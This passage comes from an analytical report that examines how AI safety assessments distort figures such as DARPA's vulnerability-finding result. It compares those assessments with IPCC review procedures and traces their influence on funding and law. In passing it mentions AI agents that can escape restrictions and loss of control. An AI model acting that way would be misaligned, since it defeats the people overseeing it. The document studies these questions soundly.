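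Probably no single system matched the joint total. Team Atlanta's winning system was unavailable for every challenge based on one Java project, which contained seven of the planted flaws. The second- and third-place systems stopped working partway through the final. DARPA's announcement doesn't give each team's count.

The phrase "present in real software" is also misleading, because the organisers had planted the flaws. They could calculate a percentage only because they knew how many they had planted, whereas nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws a large program contains. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and DARPA rightly reported those as a number without a percentage.

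The planted flaws were not all hard to find, either. Zhang and colleagues ran a conventional fuzzer, a program that feeds software many altered inputs to see which ones make it crash. It found 34 of the 63 flaws (54%) without any language model, though it had an easier task than the competitors because the researchers pointed it at the vulnerable parts of the code. The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, so their AI components probably made a difference, but a smaller one than readers would infer from "77%".

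DARPA later corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63, which raised the joint result to 86%. The correction is undated, so Bengio and colleagues may have read the earlier version. Their sentence credits one agent with the work of seven and now also understates what the seven achieved. DARPA's page also wrongly states that teams patched 68% of the vulnerabilities they identified. They patched 43 of 54, which is 80%, while 68% is the share they patched of all 63 planted flaws.

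The 2026 edition's key points on cyberattacks add that the 77% placed the agent in the "top 5% of over 400 (mostly human) teams". DARPA's contest had 42 teams in the semifinal and seven in the final, and every finalist was an autonomous system. The key points seem to have merged DARPA's result with one from a different competition. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that AI teams reached the top 5% in a hacking contest with 400 teams.

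The main text is better, because Bengio and colleagues name DARPA's competition and explain that the organisers introduced the flaws, but it still wrongly credits the 77% to "one AI system". They could have said, in hardly any more words, that seven AI systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws that organisers had planted in open-source software.

### From advisers to governments

The 2026 edition gives two sizes for its writing team. Its description of the process puts the team at "over 30 members", which fits the contributor list of 33 writers plus Bengio as chair. The introduction says "the writing team included over 100 independent experts", a number that includes the Expert Advisory Panel. The executive summary's wording, "with guidance from" over 100 experts, is more accurate.

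The introduction's wording matters because readers treat writing a report as stronger support for it than advising on it. The writers were free to reject the advisers' comments, so saying that a hundred experts wrote the report implies much more agreement than the process required.

Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's members as nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Only 29 of these are countries, so shortening the phrase to "over 30 countries" would be slightly wrong. Leaving out that the members were nominated is more serious, because a government that nominates an adviser is not endorsing the result by doing so.

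Accounts of the series have made that second change in several ways. A UK government page describes the panel as "made up of 30 countries" and credits it with overseeing the work, although the 2026 edition's disclaimer assigns oversight to the chair. The MIT Media Lab's page about the January 2025 edition calls it "supported by 30 nations, the OECD, UN, and EU". A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article goes further, stating that the 30 nations at the Bletchley summit "commissioned" the same edition. The UK government page names only the UK as commissioning the report it describes.

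These accounts may not have copied one another, and "supported" has some basis. The 2026 disclaimer refers to governments that "supported its development", and the edition opens with forewords by a British and an Indian minister. But supporting a report's development means helping to get it written, and the same disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent those governments' views. A campaigner who cites "a report backed by 30 governments" in an argument about extinction or regulation would be claiming an agreement that those governments never made.

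### A catastrophe for science

Some distortions don't involve figures. The UN panel's press release for its July report quoted Bengio as saying that "science currently cannot guarantee" that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm" as its capabilities increase, either on its own or through malicious users. Xinhua reproduced the passage. The quote means that scientists don't know enough to rule out such harm, which could affect anyone.

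The Jerusalem Post's web page title, *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, wrongly named science as what AI could harm. Search engines and some social networks display this title, but the headline above the article is accurate: "UN panel warns AI is outpacing scientific understanding, government policy". The article is Reuters's text, with Bengio's sentence intact. The newspaper updated the page 16 minutes after publishing it, so perhaps an editor corrected the headline and overlooked the page title.

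"Could cause catastrophic harm" is a fair paraphrase of Bengio, since a scientist who can't guarantee that something won't happen accepts that it could. But "to science" was added, so people who saw the link without opening it were told that AI threatened research. Anyone who opened it could correct the mistake within seconds. Discovering that seven systems had become one is much harder, because it takes a second document and some arithmetic.

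### How common are such changes?

Research in other fields suggests that these cases are ordinary. Greenberg (2009), in *How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority*, traced through 242 medical papers the belief that a protein called beta-amyloid builds up in and injures the muscles of patients with a rare muscle disease. Of ten early papers with original data, six weakened or contradicted the belief, but the four that supported it received 94% of later citations to the ten. Greenberg also found authors who cited a hypothesis as if it were a fact.

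A long reference list can therefore reflect researchers' citing habits as much as the evidence. Synthesis documents carry this risk because other authors cite them instead of the original studies. Anyone who now cites the 2026 edition for the 77% makes the claim look better supported without having checked it.

Journalists often get blamed for exaggeration that began in press releases. *The Association Between Exaggeration in Health Related Science News and Academic Press Releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the research papers they described and with 668 news stories. It found exaggerated health advice in 40% of the releases, exaggerated claims of cause and effect in 33%, and exaggerated conclusions about humans from animal studies in 36%.

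| Type of exaggeration | News stories with it when the press release had it | News stories with it when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal research | 86% | 10% |

Sumner and colleagues observed these releases without changing them, so the table doesn't prove that exaggerated releases caused exaggerated news. Press officers and journalists may overstate some of the same findings independently. But the gaps are large, and the simplest explanation is that journalists under time pressure follow the text they receive. The researchers found little evidence that studies got more coverage when their releases were exaggerated.

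Chatbots add another step at which details can disappear. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries that ten language models had written of scientific texts. They looked for conclusions broader than the original, such as a treatment that "was effective" in one group of patients becoming one that "is effective". Some models drew these broader conclusions in 26–73% of their summaries. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in people's. Those models are now old, and the results may not apply to current ones, but Reuters made the same type of error when it described certain software tasks as AI's tasks in general.

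### Where the errors began

| Claim | Changes in the synthesis document | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 2026 edition dropped the possible acceleration; UN panel's summary dropped the success rate | Reuters replaced length with complexity and software tasks with AI tasks in general |
| 77% of vulnerabilities | 2026 edition credited seven systems' work to one, described planted flaws as "present" and apparently merged two contests | None traced |
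| Authorship and backing | 2026 edition's introduction counted advisers as part of the writing team | Other accounts turned nominees into countries and help with development into support for the report |
| Catastrophic harm | None | The Jerusalem Post's page title made science the victim |

The earlier errors are less obvious than the later ones but probably do more damage. A careful journalist who copied the 77% sentence word for word would still have misinformed readers while citing a respectable source. Several of the synthesis errors occur in summaries, key points and introductions, while the main text is more accurate. Writers have to cut words to keep those passages short, and "together", "planted" and "at 80% success" look unnecessary.

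Brevity only partly explains these changes. The UN panel included "one study" and "certain software tasks" in its own executive summary, and the claim about 400 teams became longer as it became less accurate.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

The best test so far is *Claims of Causality in Health News* (Adams et al., 2019), which randomly assigned 312 health research press releases from nine British press offices to different edits before publication. Some edits matched the strength of the headline and main claims to the evidence, and others added an explicit warning that the study could not show cause and effect.

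The press offices did not always use the edits, which diluted the results. Among releases assigned an edit to their claims, 56% of news headlines matched the evidence, against 52% among the others. When the researchers instead grouped releases by the wording the offices actually issued, the figures were 60% and 32%. About 20% of news stories included a warning when the release had one, and none did otherwise. The second comparison is less reliable, because offices that accepted the edits may have differed in other ways. Cautious wording did not seem to reduce coverage, although fear of losing coverage is a common excuse for leaving it out.

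Most journalists left the warning out even when they had it, so a separate caveat at the bottom of a press release gives limited protection. It is probably safer to put the limit in the claim itself, for example by writing "seven systems together", than to explain in a later sentence that the result was joint.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that chatbots were nearly twice as likely to produce overgeneralised summaries when asked to avoid inaccuracies as when simply asked for a summary. They recommended lowering a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how much its wording varies, and testing models for overgeneralisation before people rely on their summaries.

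None of this research tested AI assessments, but their writers could start with a check that takes less work. Before publication, someone who did not write the summary could compare each of its figures with the main text and then with the cited source. Comparing the 77% with the main text would have shown that organisers had planted the flaws. The number of systems was wrong in both the summary and the main text, so the checker would have found that mistake only by opening DARPA's page.

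## How do AI assessments compare with the IPCC?

The 2026 International AI Safety Report went through several rounds of comments but still credited one AI agent with the work of seven. The IPCC collects far more comments and publishes written answers to them, yet it once printed a false date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers. People still treat its procedures as the standard for AI assessments. Some would be easy to copy, but others depend on governments, time and public data that AI assessments lack.

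### From outline to approved summary

An IPCC report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), member governments then decide whether to go ahead, and agree on its scope, outline, schedule and budget. The governments therefore choose the questions before anyone starts writing the report.

Governments and observer organisations nominate authors for the IPCC's three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it. Each group's elected board, called its bureau, picks the authors and may add people who were not nominated. It has to balance regions, scientific views, men and women, and newcomers and veterans. For the sixth assessment, the latest complete one, an IPCC (2024) fact sheet lists 743 authors and review editors from about 2,827 nominations. A later IPCC press release gives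 721, perhaps because people join and leave during a cycle. For the seventh assessment, now under way, the bureaus picked 664 people from 3,771 nominees. Just over half of those picked come from developing countries or economies in transition.

The first draft goes to expert reviewers, and any interested expert may comment. Experts and governments then review the second draft together, along with the first version of the summary for policymakers. Governments also comment in writing on the summary's final draft. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who take no part in writing it. They check that the authors consider the comments properly and that the text reflects genuine controversies. They must also make sure that an annex describes any significant differences of scientific opinion that remain.

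Authors write a reply to every comment on the first and second drafts, and the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies once the report is final. An IPCC (2024) fact sheet on reviewing gives these totals for the sixth assessment:

| Report | First draft | Second draft | Final government review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science | 23,462 | 51,387 | 3,158 | 78,007 |
| Impacts and adaptation | 16,348 | 40,293 | 5,777 | 62,418 |
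| Limiting climate change | 21,703 | 32,555 | 4,954 | 59,212 |
| Synthesis report | None | 6,841 | None | 6,841 |
| All | 61,513 | 131,076 | 13,889 | 206,478 |

The working groups therefore had to reply in writing to nearly 186,000 comments, about 250 for every author and editor. According to the *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023), which covers the physical science group, comments had risen by more than 260% since the fourth assessment and publications on climate change by more than 500%, while author teams had not grown as fast.

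Finally, government delegates meet to approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The rules call for the lead authors' advice on whether the summary still matches the chapters. Governments only "accept" the chapters. IPCC (2024) defines acceptance as considering the chapters comprehensive, objective and balanced, without having debated each line. Authors may then change a chapter to make it consistent with the approved summary, but they have to list such changes in writing. A sceptic could object that this lets a negotiated text change the scientific chapters it summarises, although the published list would at least show which changes were made.

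The IPCC's sixth assessment cycle ran from 2015 to 2023, and its reports total around 8,000 pages (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025, *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*).

### A false date for the Himalayan glaciers

In 2007 the impacts volume of the IPCC's fourth assessment gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear "by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" if warming continued at its current rate. The Independent printed the sentence in January 2010, with a remark by India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, that the date was not based on "an iota of scientific evidence".

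The IPCC (2010) admitted on 20 January that the paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" and that its authors had not applied the required standards of evidence properly. The statement did not repeat the date, but Christopher Field, who had since taken charge of the working group, confirmed which claim it referred to, according to MIT Technology Review's *Climate change authority admits mistake* (2010). The IPCC's leaders stood by their synthesis report's broader conclusion that glacier loss would speed up this century and reduce water supplies.

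The false date for the glaciers appeared in a chapter of a 938-page IPCC volume, and the technical summary repeated part of the paragraph. Governments accept both texts without debating each line, so the IPCC's line-by-line approval could not have caught the error. The same process might have caught some of the errors in the International AI Safety Report's summaries, because it forces many people to compare a short text with a long one.

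The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, for an independent review of the IPCC's process. Harold Shapiro, an economist at Princeton, led a committee of twelve that finished within six months. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) judged the process "successful overall". Drafts of the fourth assessment had drawn 90,000 comments, and the committee found that authors on a tight schedule might not consider every comment carefully and so might miss errors that reviewers had spotted.

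Shapiro's committee wanted review editors to pick out the most significant comments. Authors would answer those in detail, give short replies to other comments on substance and ignore points of style. The IPCC seems not to have fully adopted this advice, since its 2024 fact sheet still says that every comment will get a written reply. Replying to every comment makes it easier for outsiders to check the responses, but it leaves authors less time for the most important comments.

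The committee's findings about wording are particularly relevant to AI. The working group on impacts had assigned "high confidence", which then meant an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, to some statements that had little evidence behind them and to some that were too vague to refute easily. Calibrated language would therefore do little for an AI assessment whose claims remained vague. Writers could truthfully express high confidence that AI "may" cause severe harm, but readers would learn almost nothing.

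In 2011 the IPCC adopted a protocol for correcting errors. Anyone can report one to the secretariat. The working group's leaders decide whether to pursue it, and the original authors then either draft a correction or explain why the text is right. If the authors and reviewers can't agree, independent experts examine the case. If the authors accept that the text is wrong but nobody can settle on a correction, the IPCC posts a "contested erratum" that describes the claim and the unresolved issues. A complaint that the authors reject can take eight months to resolve if each of four steps uses its full two-month limit.

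The protocol covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had, not new findings or differences of opinion. The sentence about one AI agent finding 77% of vulnerabilities would qualify for correction, because the announcement it cited had already credited the result to several competitors. DARPA's later change to the number of planted flaws would not qualify if it came after the writing was finished.

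### Passages that governments removed

Governments can also weaken a summary that contains no factual mistakes. In April 2014, delegates met in Berlin to approve the fifth assessment's summary on limiting climate change. They removed figures that sorted countries' emissions by income group and cut much of the text on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on that subject, complained publicly that delegates had blocked wording that might weaken their position in treaty negotiations.

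Delegates care about such details because people go on to use the summary. *The Politics of Approval*, a study of these sessions, describes how the summary's sentences and figures end up in ministers' speeches, news coverage and negotiations. A chart showing that emissions had grown fastest in middle-income countries could be used against those countries when states next discussed who should cut emissions.

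The income-group figures cut from the approved summary remained in the longer technical summary, but many officials read only the approved one. A defender of the procedure would say that the remaining text was harder for any government to disown. Buck and colleagues observe that delegates at UN climate talks seldom question an approved summary, because their own governments agreed to it.

An AI assessment with the same procedure would probably face similar cuts. Governments might accept a general statement that AI agents can escape restrictions but object to a chart showing which countries' companies built them. The two existing AI assessments avoid this because governments don't approve their wording.

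### Do assessments understate danger?

*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", demanding more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with what had happened since, and interviewed researchers who had worked on the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet.

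Their clearest example was sea level, which the IPCC's 2001 assessment had projected to rise by an average of less than 2 millimetres a year. The measured rise from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer sea ice had also shrunk faster than the models predicted. The projections left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, an omission that could only lower the estimated warming.

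The IPCC's 2007 assessment, which left out faster ice flow, projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. Brysse and colleagues write that the IPCC could instead have used the existing ice models with warnings, combined several rough methods, or presented its range as a probable minimum. Some scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres.

Brysse and colleagues attribute the pattern to professional habits as well as outside pressure. Scientists value restraint, and they suffer more for raising a false alarm than for missing a real danger. In February 1992, NASA researchers warned that a large hole might open in the ozone layer over the Arctic that spring. The winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story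 to tell".

IPCC authors who worked on the ice-sheet estimate told the researchers that it was the best judgement they could make with the evidence they had. This is a serious defence, because a projection can prove too low without its authors having been timid, and research that appeared after the deadline could not have informed it. There are also few cases, several of the comparisons overlap, and Brysse and colleagues acknowledge exceptions. The IPCC predicted more warming in its first assessment than occurred, and its view of future hurricanes was somewhat stronger than a later expert group's.

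The glacier error is also evidence against a general rule that the IPCC understates danger, because it made the danger look much more immediate than it was. Critics had also accused the impacts group of emphasising harmful effects in its summary. Brysse and colleagues mainly studied the physical science group, so the direction of error may depend on the subject and the team. Raising every IPCC estimate to correct for understatement would make some of them less accurate.

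The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report erred in both directions, understating the pace of METR's trend and overstating what one AI system did in DARPA's contest. Nobody can yet repeat Brysse and colleagues' comparison for AI, because the AI assessments have made few numerical projections and most of those are for future dates.

### Four processes side by side

The IPCC gives governments far more control than any of the AI processes do, and it also leaves outsiders far more material to check.

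| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions it? | Member governments | UK government, after the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly | Conference organisers, with Singaporean government support |
| Who chooses the authors? | Elected bureaus, mostly from nominees | The chair | Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly votes | The organisers |
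| Who approves the wording? | Governments for the summary; lead authors for chapters | The chair | Panel members, by "broad" agreement | The writers, after comments from participants |
| How are comments published? | In full, with the authors' replies | Reviewers' names, without the changes they obtained | July report has no chapter on method | Contributors' names |
| How are errors corrected? | Public protocol and posted corrections | Updates between editions, mainly for new evidence | Panel expects to update its unedited September brief | Revised edition |
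| How often does it appear? | Every five to seven years | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with thematic briefs | 2025 and 2026 so far |

The chair of the International AI Safety Report could publish reviewers' comments and the writers' replies without giving governments more power. Some thirty nominees and a few dozen organisations comment, so the workload would be a small fraction of the IPCC's. Some companies might comment less frankly if rivals could read their comments, but readers could see what each reviewer had changed.

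### The proposal for two bodies

In July 2024, before the UN had decided what kind of panel to create, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative brought experts together to discuss the options. The resulting paper, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), concluded that no single institution could do the whole job. Broad membership gives a report political support but slows it down. Covering more topics attracts more countries but gives them more to disagree about. Requiring peer-reviewed research makes a report more rigorous but excludes the latest information, much of which companies hold.

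They therefore recommended two separate efforts. The UN would run a process like the IPCC's, in which governments and scientists would work together over several years on broad reports about AI's benefits and risks. A separate group of independent scientists would publish at least once a year on the risks of the most advanced AI. Governments might endorse the questions for its reports but would have little say in the answers, leaving the scientists freer to discuss forecasts and scenarios.

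The yearly report would need a permanent host, and each candidate had a weakness. A network of government AI safety institutes would have technical knowledge but few members outside wealthy countries. The OECD had long experience with yearly expert reports, but it had a reputation as a rich nations' club, and China was unlikely to join as an equal partner. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was more independent and inclusive but often depended on funding for individual projects.

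The UN did not follow Pouget and colleagues' plan. Its panel has the broad scope they wanted, but it works to a yearly timetable and its members write the reports without government approval. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a similar approach, a scientist-led process at the UN, might dilute the discussion of AI risks and still lack the political support that government involvement brings.

The feared dilution has not happened so far. The panel's first thematic brief was about loss of control, and its critics at Umeå University complained that its July report gave catastrophic risk too much prominence. The two AI assessments now differ less than Pouget and colleagues intended, since both are yearly, led by scientists and without government approval. Yoshua Bengio leads both, which should make coordination easy. But Pouget and colleagues had advised against tying the two too closely together,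 because trouble in one could then spread to the other.

### Political weight and deadlock

Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, he warns that too much government involvement can damage an assessment's scientific credibility, but that policymakers may ignore findings from scientists who are completely cut off from governments. Developing countries had argued for a limited channel through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and for a bigger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

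Nearly everyone agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance, but by Oweke's count, four of the panel's forty members work mainly for large American technology firms. Excluding governments therefore did not exclude every outside interest, and a government that disliked a finding could cite those four members as a reason to dismiss it.

A report can gain influence without government approval. Pouget and colleagues mention the Stern Review of 2006, a study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned. The UN used the review in its own work even though it had no formal link to any UN process. The International AI Safety Report has a similar origin. But Stern's readers could already rely on the IPCC's approved summaries, so the review did not have to establish by itself that climate change was real.

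Government involvement has recently stalled decisions at the IPCC. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that a meeting in Addis Ababa in October was the sixth in a row at which governments failed to agree on when to publish the next three working group reports. Some governments want all three published in time for the 2028 "global stocktake", a UN review of progress on climate change. Others, with India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal, want at least one published later. Governments also failed to agree on a budget, which left the IPCC with a "serious funding crisis".

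The case for waiting is partly practical. The IPCC did not select authors until August 2025, and Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, notes that finishing in time for the stocktake would leave less than three years for the work. Bomzan writes for the Third World Network, a campaign group. One of the four timetables still under consideration in Addis Ababa would have all three reports out by September 2028, while another would delay the last until July 2029.

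Governments met again online in the first week of December. They agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off a decision on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). IPCC chair Jim Skea had said in April that publication by the end of 2028 required a decision before the end of 2026. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the IPCC's upbeat press release "misleading" and said that work could continue only "under very difficult conditions".

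Consensus lets a few governments hold up everyone else. One proposed remedy for an AI body is to decide by supermajority. If the IPCC's 195 members needed a three-quarters majority, 147 votes would be enough to pass a decision, and blocking it would take 49 governments instead of one. A handful of objectors could then no longer block a report, but the rule would not settle a dispute between two large camps.

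A supermajority rule has a further drawback in AI, because a few countries matter much more than the rest. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so even if 150 governments approved a finding about those companies' systems, it would have limited practical effect if the United States and China both rejected it. The United States has already declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which required no vote. An outvoted government could still walk away, and the approved text would then lack the acceptance by all sides that makes IPCC summaries useful in negotiations.

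The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, opposes creating an IPCC for AI. The IPCC's record gives some support to this view. Governments have removed inconvenient material from a summary, reviewers have missed a glaring error, and a dispute over dates has threatened the budget. Even Pouget and colleagues, who favour an IPCC-like process, concede that similar bodies have failed to gain the same influence and that intergovernmental institutions are increasingly gridlocked. An official consensus could also make a mistaken view harder to challenge.

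But without an international assessment, governments would rely more on national agencies, the press and AI companies for information about AI. Those sources also make mistakes, and few of them publish their reviewers' comments or have a procedure for handling contested corrections. The objections apply most strongly to a single official body whose wording governments control, and less to several scientific reports whose conclusions can differ.

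### How far does the comparison hold?

The most obvious difference is how fast the subject changes. At METR's seven-month doubling time, the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete would grow about 4,000-fold in a seven-year IPCC cycle, doubling twelve times. An outline that governments approved at the start would almost certainly omit whatever mattered most by the end. Climate scientists face a milder version of this problem. In the survey of physical science authors, most preferred to wait for the next round of shared climate modelling before writing another assessment, but many wanted an earlier update because policymakers needed one.

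AI has no equivalent of that shared modelling. Climate research centres run the same experiments on their models and publish the results, so IPCC authors can compare dozens of models on equal terms. Outside testers can do something similar with released AI systems. But as Pouget and colleagues point out, much of the latest information on capabilities and use is proprietary, and competition or legal worries may influence what companies share. They suggest that trusted intermediaries collect data from developers and remove sensitive details before passing it on. An IPCC-style review can't make up for missing data, because reviewers can only check what authors could see.

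The IPCC's rules on sources would also cause problems for an AI assessment. They prioritize peer-reviewed work, treat newspapers and magazines as generally invalid sources of scientific information, and ban blogs. Industry reports are allowed if authors check their quality. An AI assessment that followed these rules strictly would lose many of the announcements and test results that developers and independent evaluators post on their own websites. It would be more rigorous but would often describe systems that few people still used.

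Climate science was still unsettled when governments set up the IPCC in 1988. According to Brysse and colleagues, the IPCC first definitely attributed global warming to human activity in 1995. An assessment can therefore be worth having before scientists agree on the central question, and repeated reports can record how the evidence changes. By that standard, it is too early to fault the AI assessments for not settling how likely loss of control is.

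AI might eventually speed up the IPCC's kind of review by sorting 200,000 comments, finding duplicates and flagging the ones that point to a factual error. But Buck and colleagues argue that much of the IPCC's value comes from the discussions in which scientists, and then governments, arrive at a shared account. AI could reduce the time spent reading comments without shortening those negotiations. The IPCC's member governments would also have to agree by consensus on any comprehensive policy for using it.

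## Have these documents changed research, funding or law?

Most AI safety documents call for some action, and in several cases something similar happened soon afterwards. To show that a document caused what followed, someone would also need evidence that events would have gone differently without it. These documents could have affected what researchers study, what funders pay for, what governments do, and what the press and public discuss. The evidence varies across these effects and is strongest for one set of grants in 2015. Researchers have run proper experiments only on the effect on public opinion, and most of those concern climate change.

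### Grants after the 2015 letter

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held its Puerto Rico conference and released its open letter. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million that month, according to Business Insider's *We now know how Elon Musk's $10 million donation will help*. The institute then invited research proposals and received almost 300. In July, Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that 37 teams would share about $7 million over three years. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) gave the programme's purpose as "keeping AI robust and beneficial", a phrase taken almost directly from the letter's title.

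Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, worked with the institute as it judged the proposals, concluded that there were more good ones than the money would cover, and recommended another $1,186,000. The call for proposals, which Musk's gift had paid for, therefore brought in new money. It is less clear whether the letter prompted the gift, because the conference that produced the letter might have persuaded Musk by itself.

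*A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, puts Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety at $1.19 million in 2015, which matches that single grant. Spending rose to $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017, although $30 million of the 2017 total was one grant to OpenAI. This growth came later, but that doesn't establish cause, because a funder that was already interested in the subject and was watching AI improve might have spent the money anyway.

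### Do the agendas steer researchers?

The evidence of influence on research is strongest for *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces a line from it to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others on training AI systems from human preferences. Researchers now call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the number of papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025.

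But Christiano also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, so both papers may just reflect what he already wanted to work on. Most of the growth came after companies had made RLHF a standard way to train chatbots, which gave researchers a commercial reason to study it. Later papers that cite *Concrete Problems* or use its categories show that other people found its vocabulary useful, but not that it changed what they studied.

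Grants and research activity are poor guides to each other. In the same dataset, papers on interpretability rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, although the field received only about $1 million in itemised grants. Funding for AI governance, by contrast, outpaced publications. Grant figures leave out what companies spend on their own researchers, which may explain part of the mismatch.

The list in the Singapore Consensus is meant to inform research funding, but its link to new grants is much less clear than the 2015 letter's. A call for proposals that cited the list, or the International AI Safety Report, would be only modest evidence of influence, because funders often cite an authority for a plan they have already made. It would be stronger evidence if a funder started paying for a topic it had ignored and gave the list as its reason.

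### From the extinction statement to Bletchley

On 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the world's first AI safety institute. He quoted the extinction statement in the same speech, as The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) reported. He credited it to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts", according to Jersey Evening Post's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023). Sunak also proposed a global expert panel, an idea that led to the International AI Safety Report.

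The quotation shows that the speechwriters knew of the statement and expected the public to take it seriously, but not that the institute exists because of it. In April 2023, a month before the Center for AI Safety published the statement, the government had already promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, which later became the institute. ChatGPT had been out for months, and OpenAI had just released GPT-4. The statement may have mattered more to how ministers justified the policy, since it let them talk about extinction without sounding eccentric.

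Sunak was selective about which of the 2023 texts he endorsed. According to The Guardian's *Sunak announces UK AI safety institute but declines to support moratorium* (2023), he rejected the halt to advanced development that the pause letter had called for. Sunak (2023) began *Prime Minister's speech on AI* by calling himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology. The extinction statement fitted easily into such a speech because it did not commit the government to any specific action.

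Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes at about the same time. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the names, and the institutes became the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. The 2023 statements may have contributed to the institutes' founding, but they had little influence on what later governments wanted the institutes to do.

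People who sit on official committees may have more influence than people who sign letters. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) credits AI researchers with contributing to more than 30 national and international strategies. It also credits them with work on ethics guidelines that the European commissioner Margrethe Vestager indicated would be the basis for EU regulation. It also lists the 2015 conference and the Asilomar principles, after which other groups issued over a dozen more sets. The guidelines have a documented route into law, but for the letters and principles the study mainly gives the order of events.

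### The reports in law and official guidance

The most specific evidence that the International AI Safety Report has affected legislation comes from a private meeting in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarised the discussion without naming the speakers. The discussion covered SB 53, a Californian law on the most advanced AI models, whose incident-reporting rules draw on the international report and on a report for the state. Participants also noted that three of the international report's categories, misuse, malfunction and systemic risk, appear in Chinese AI law.

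Shared categories are better evidence of influence than dates because they can point to a particular source. If the participants were right, Chinese law uses the report's way of sorting risks, and California drew on the report for its rules on reporting incidents. That would be influence, but it wouldn't show that either place's rules are stricter than they would otherwise have been. California also had its own report, which might have been enough by itself. Anonymous remarks are weaker evidence than drafting records, which would show what each law took from the report and who added it.

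The report perhaps serves only as background in official guidance. An Australian government web page on Bengio and colleagues' 2026 edition summarises the findings and names the Australian member of the Expert Advisory Panel, Liming Zhu. Officials add that uncertainty about future progress "highlights a further need" for risk management by developers, researchers and policymakers. They thus drew a mild practical conclusion from a report that makes no recommendations, but the page attaches no rule or budget to it.

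### Requests with no visible result

The pause letter attracted attention, but its central request, a six-month halt, was not met. No leading laboratory announced one and no government imposed one, as many of the signatories had expected.

The summits of 2026 also produced little that was traceable to the reports. According to Tanner and colleagues, leaders at the G7 summit in France in June discussed supply chains, infrastructure and incident sharing, and adopted nine declarations, including one on child safety online. The declarations didn't mention the G7's own framework for companies to report on AI risks. In Geneva in July, the UN panel presented its preliminary report to the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Some participants in the private meeting thought the report had helped extend the UN's attention from building capacity in poorer countries to safety and security.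 Others found the discussion in Geneva abstract.

One reason may be that a report showing a risk is serious doesn't necessarily change what governments want most from an international meeting. In the more than 1,500 written submissions to the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

Elsewhere, policy moved in the other direction. The EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, and an American executive order in June created a voluntary arrangement for early government access to new models while ruling out compulsory licensing. Anyone who counts favorable laws as evidence of the reports' influence should also count these decisions as evidence against it. They don't prove that the reports had no effect, because the rules might have been even looser without them.

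### The community behind many of the documents

A letter and the grant that follows it can have a common cause, such as a group of people who already agree. Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied such a group from the inside in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge, which grew out of effective altruism, concern for the long-term future and the study of existential risk.

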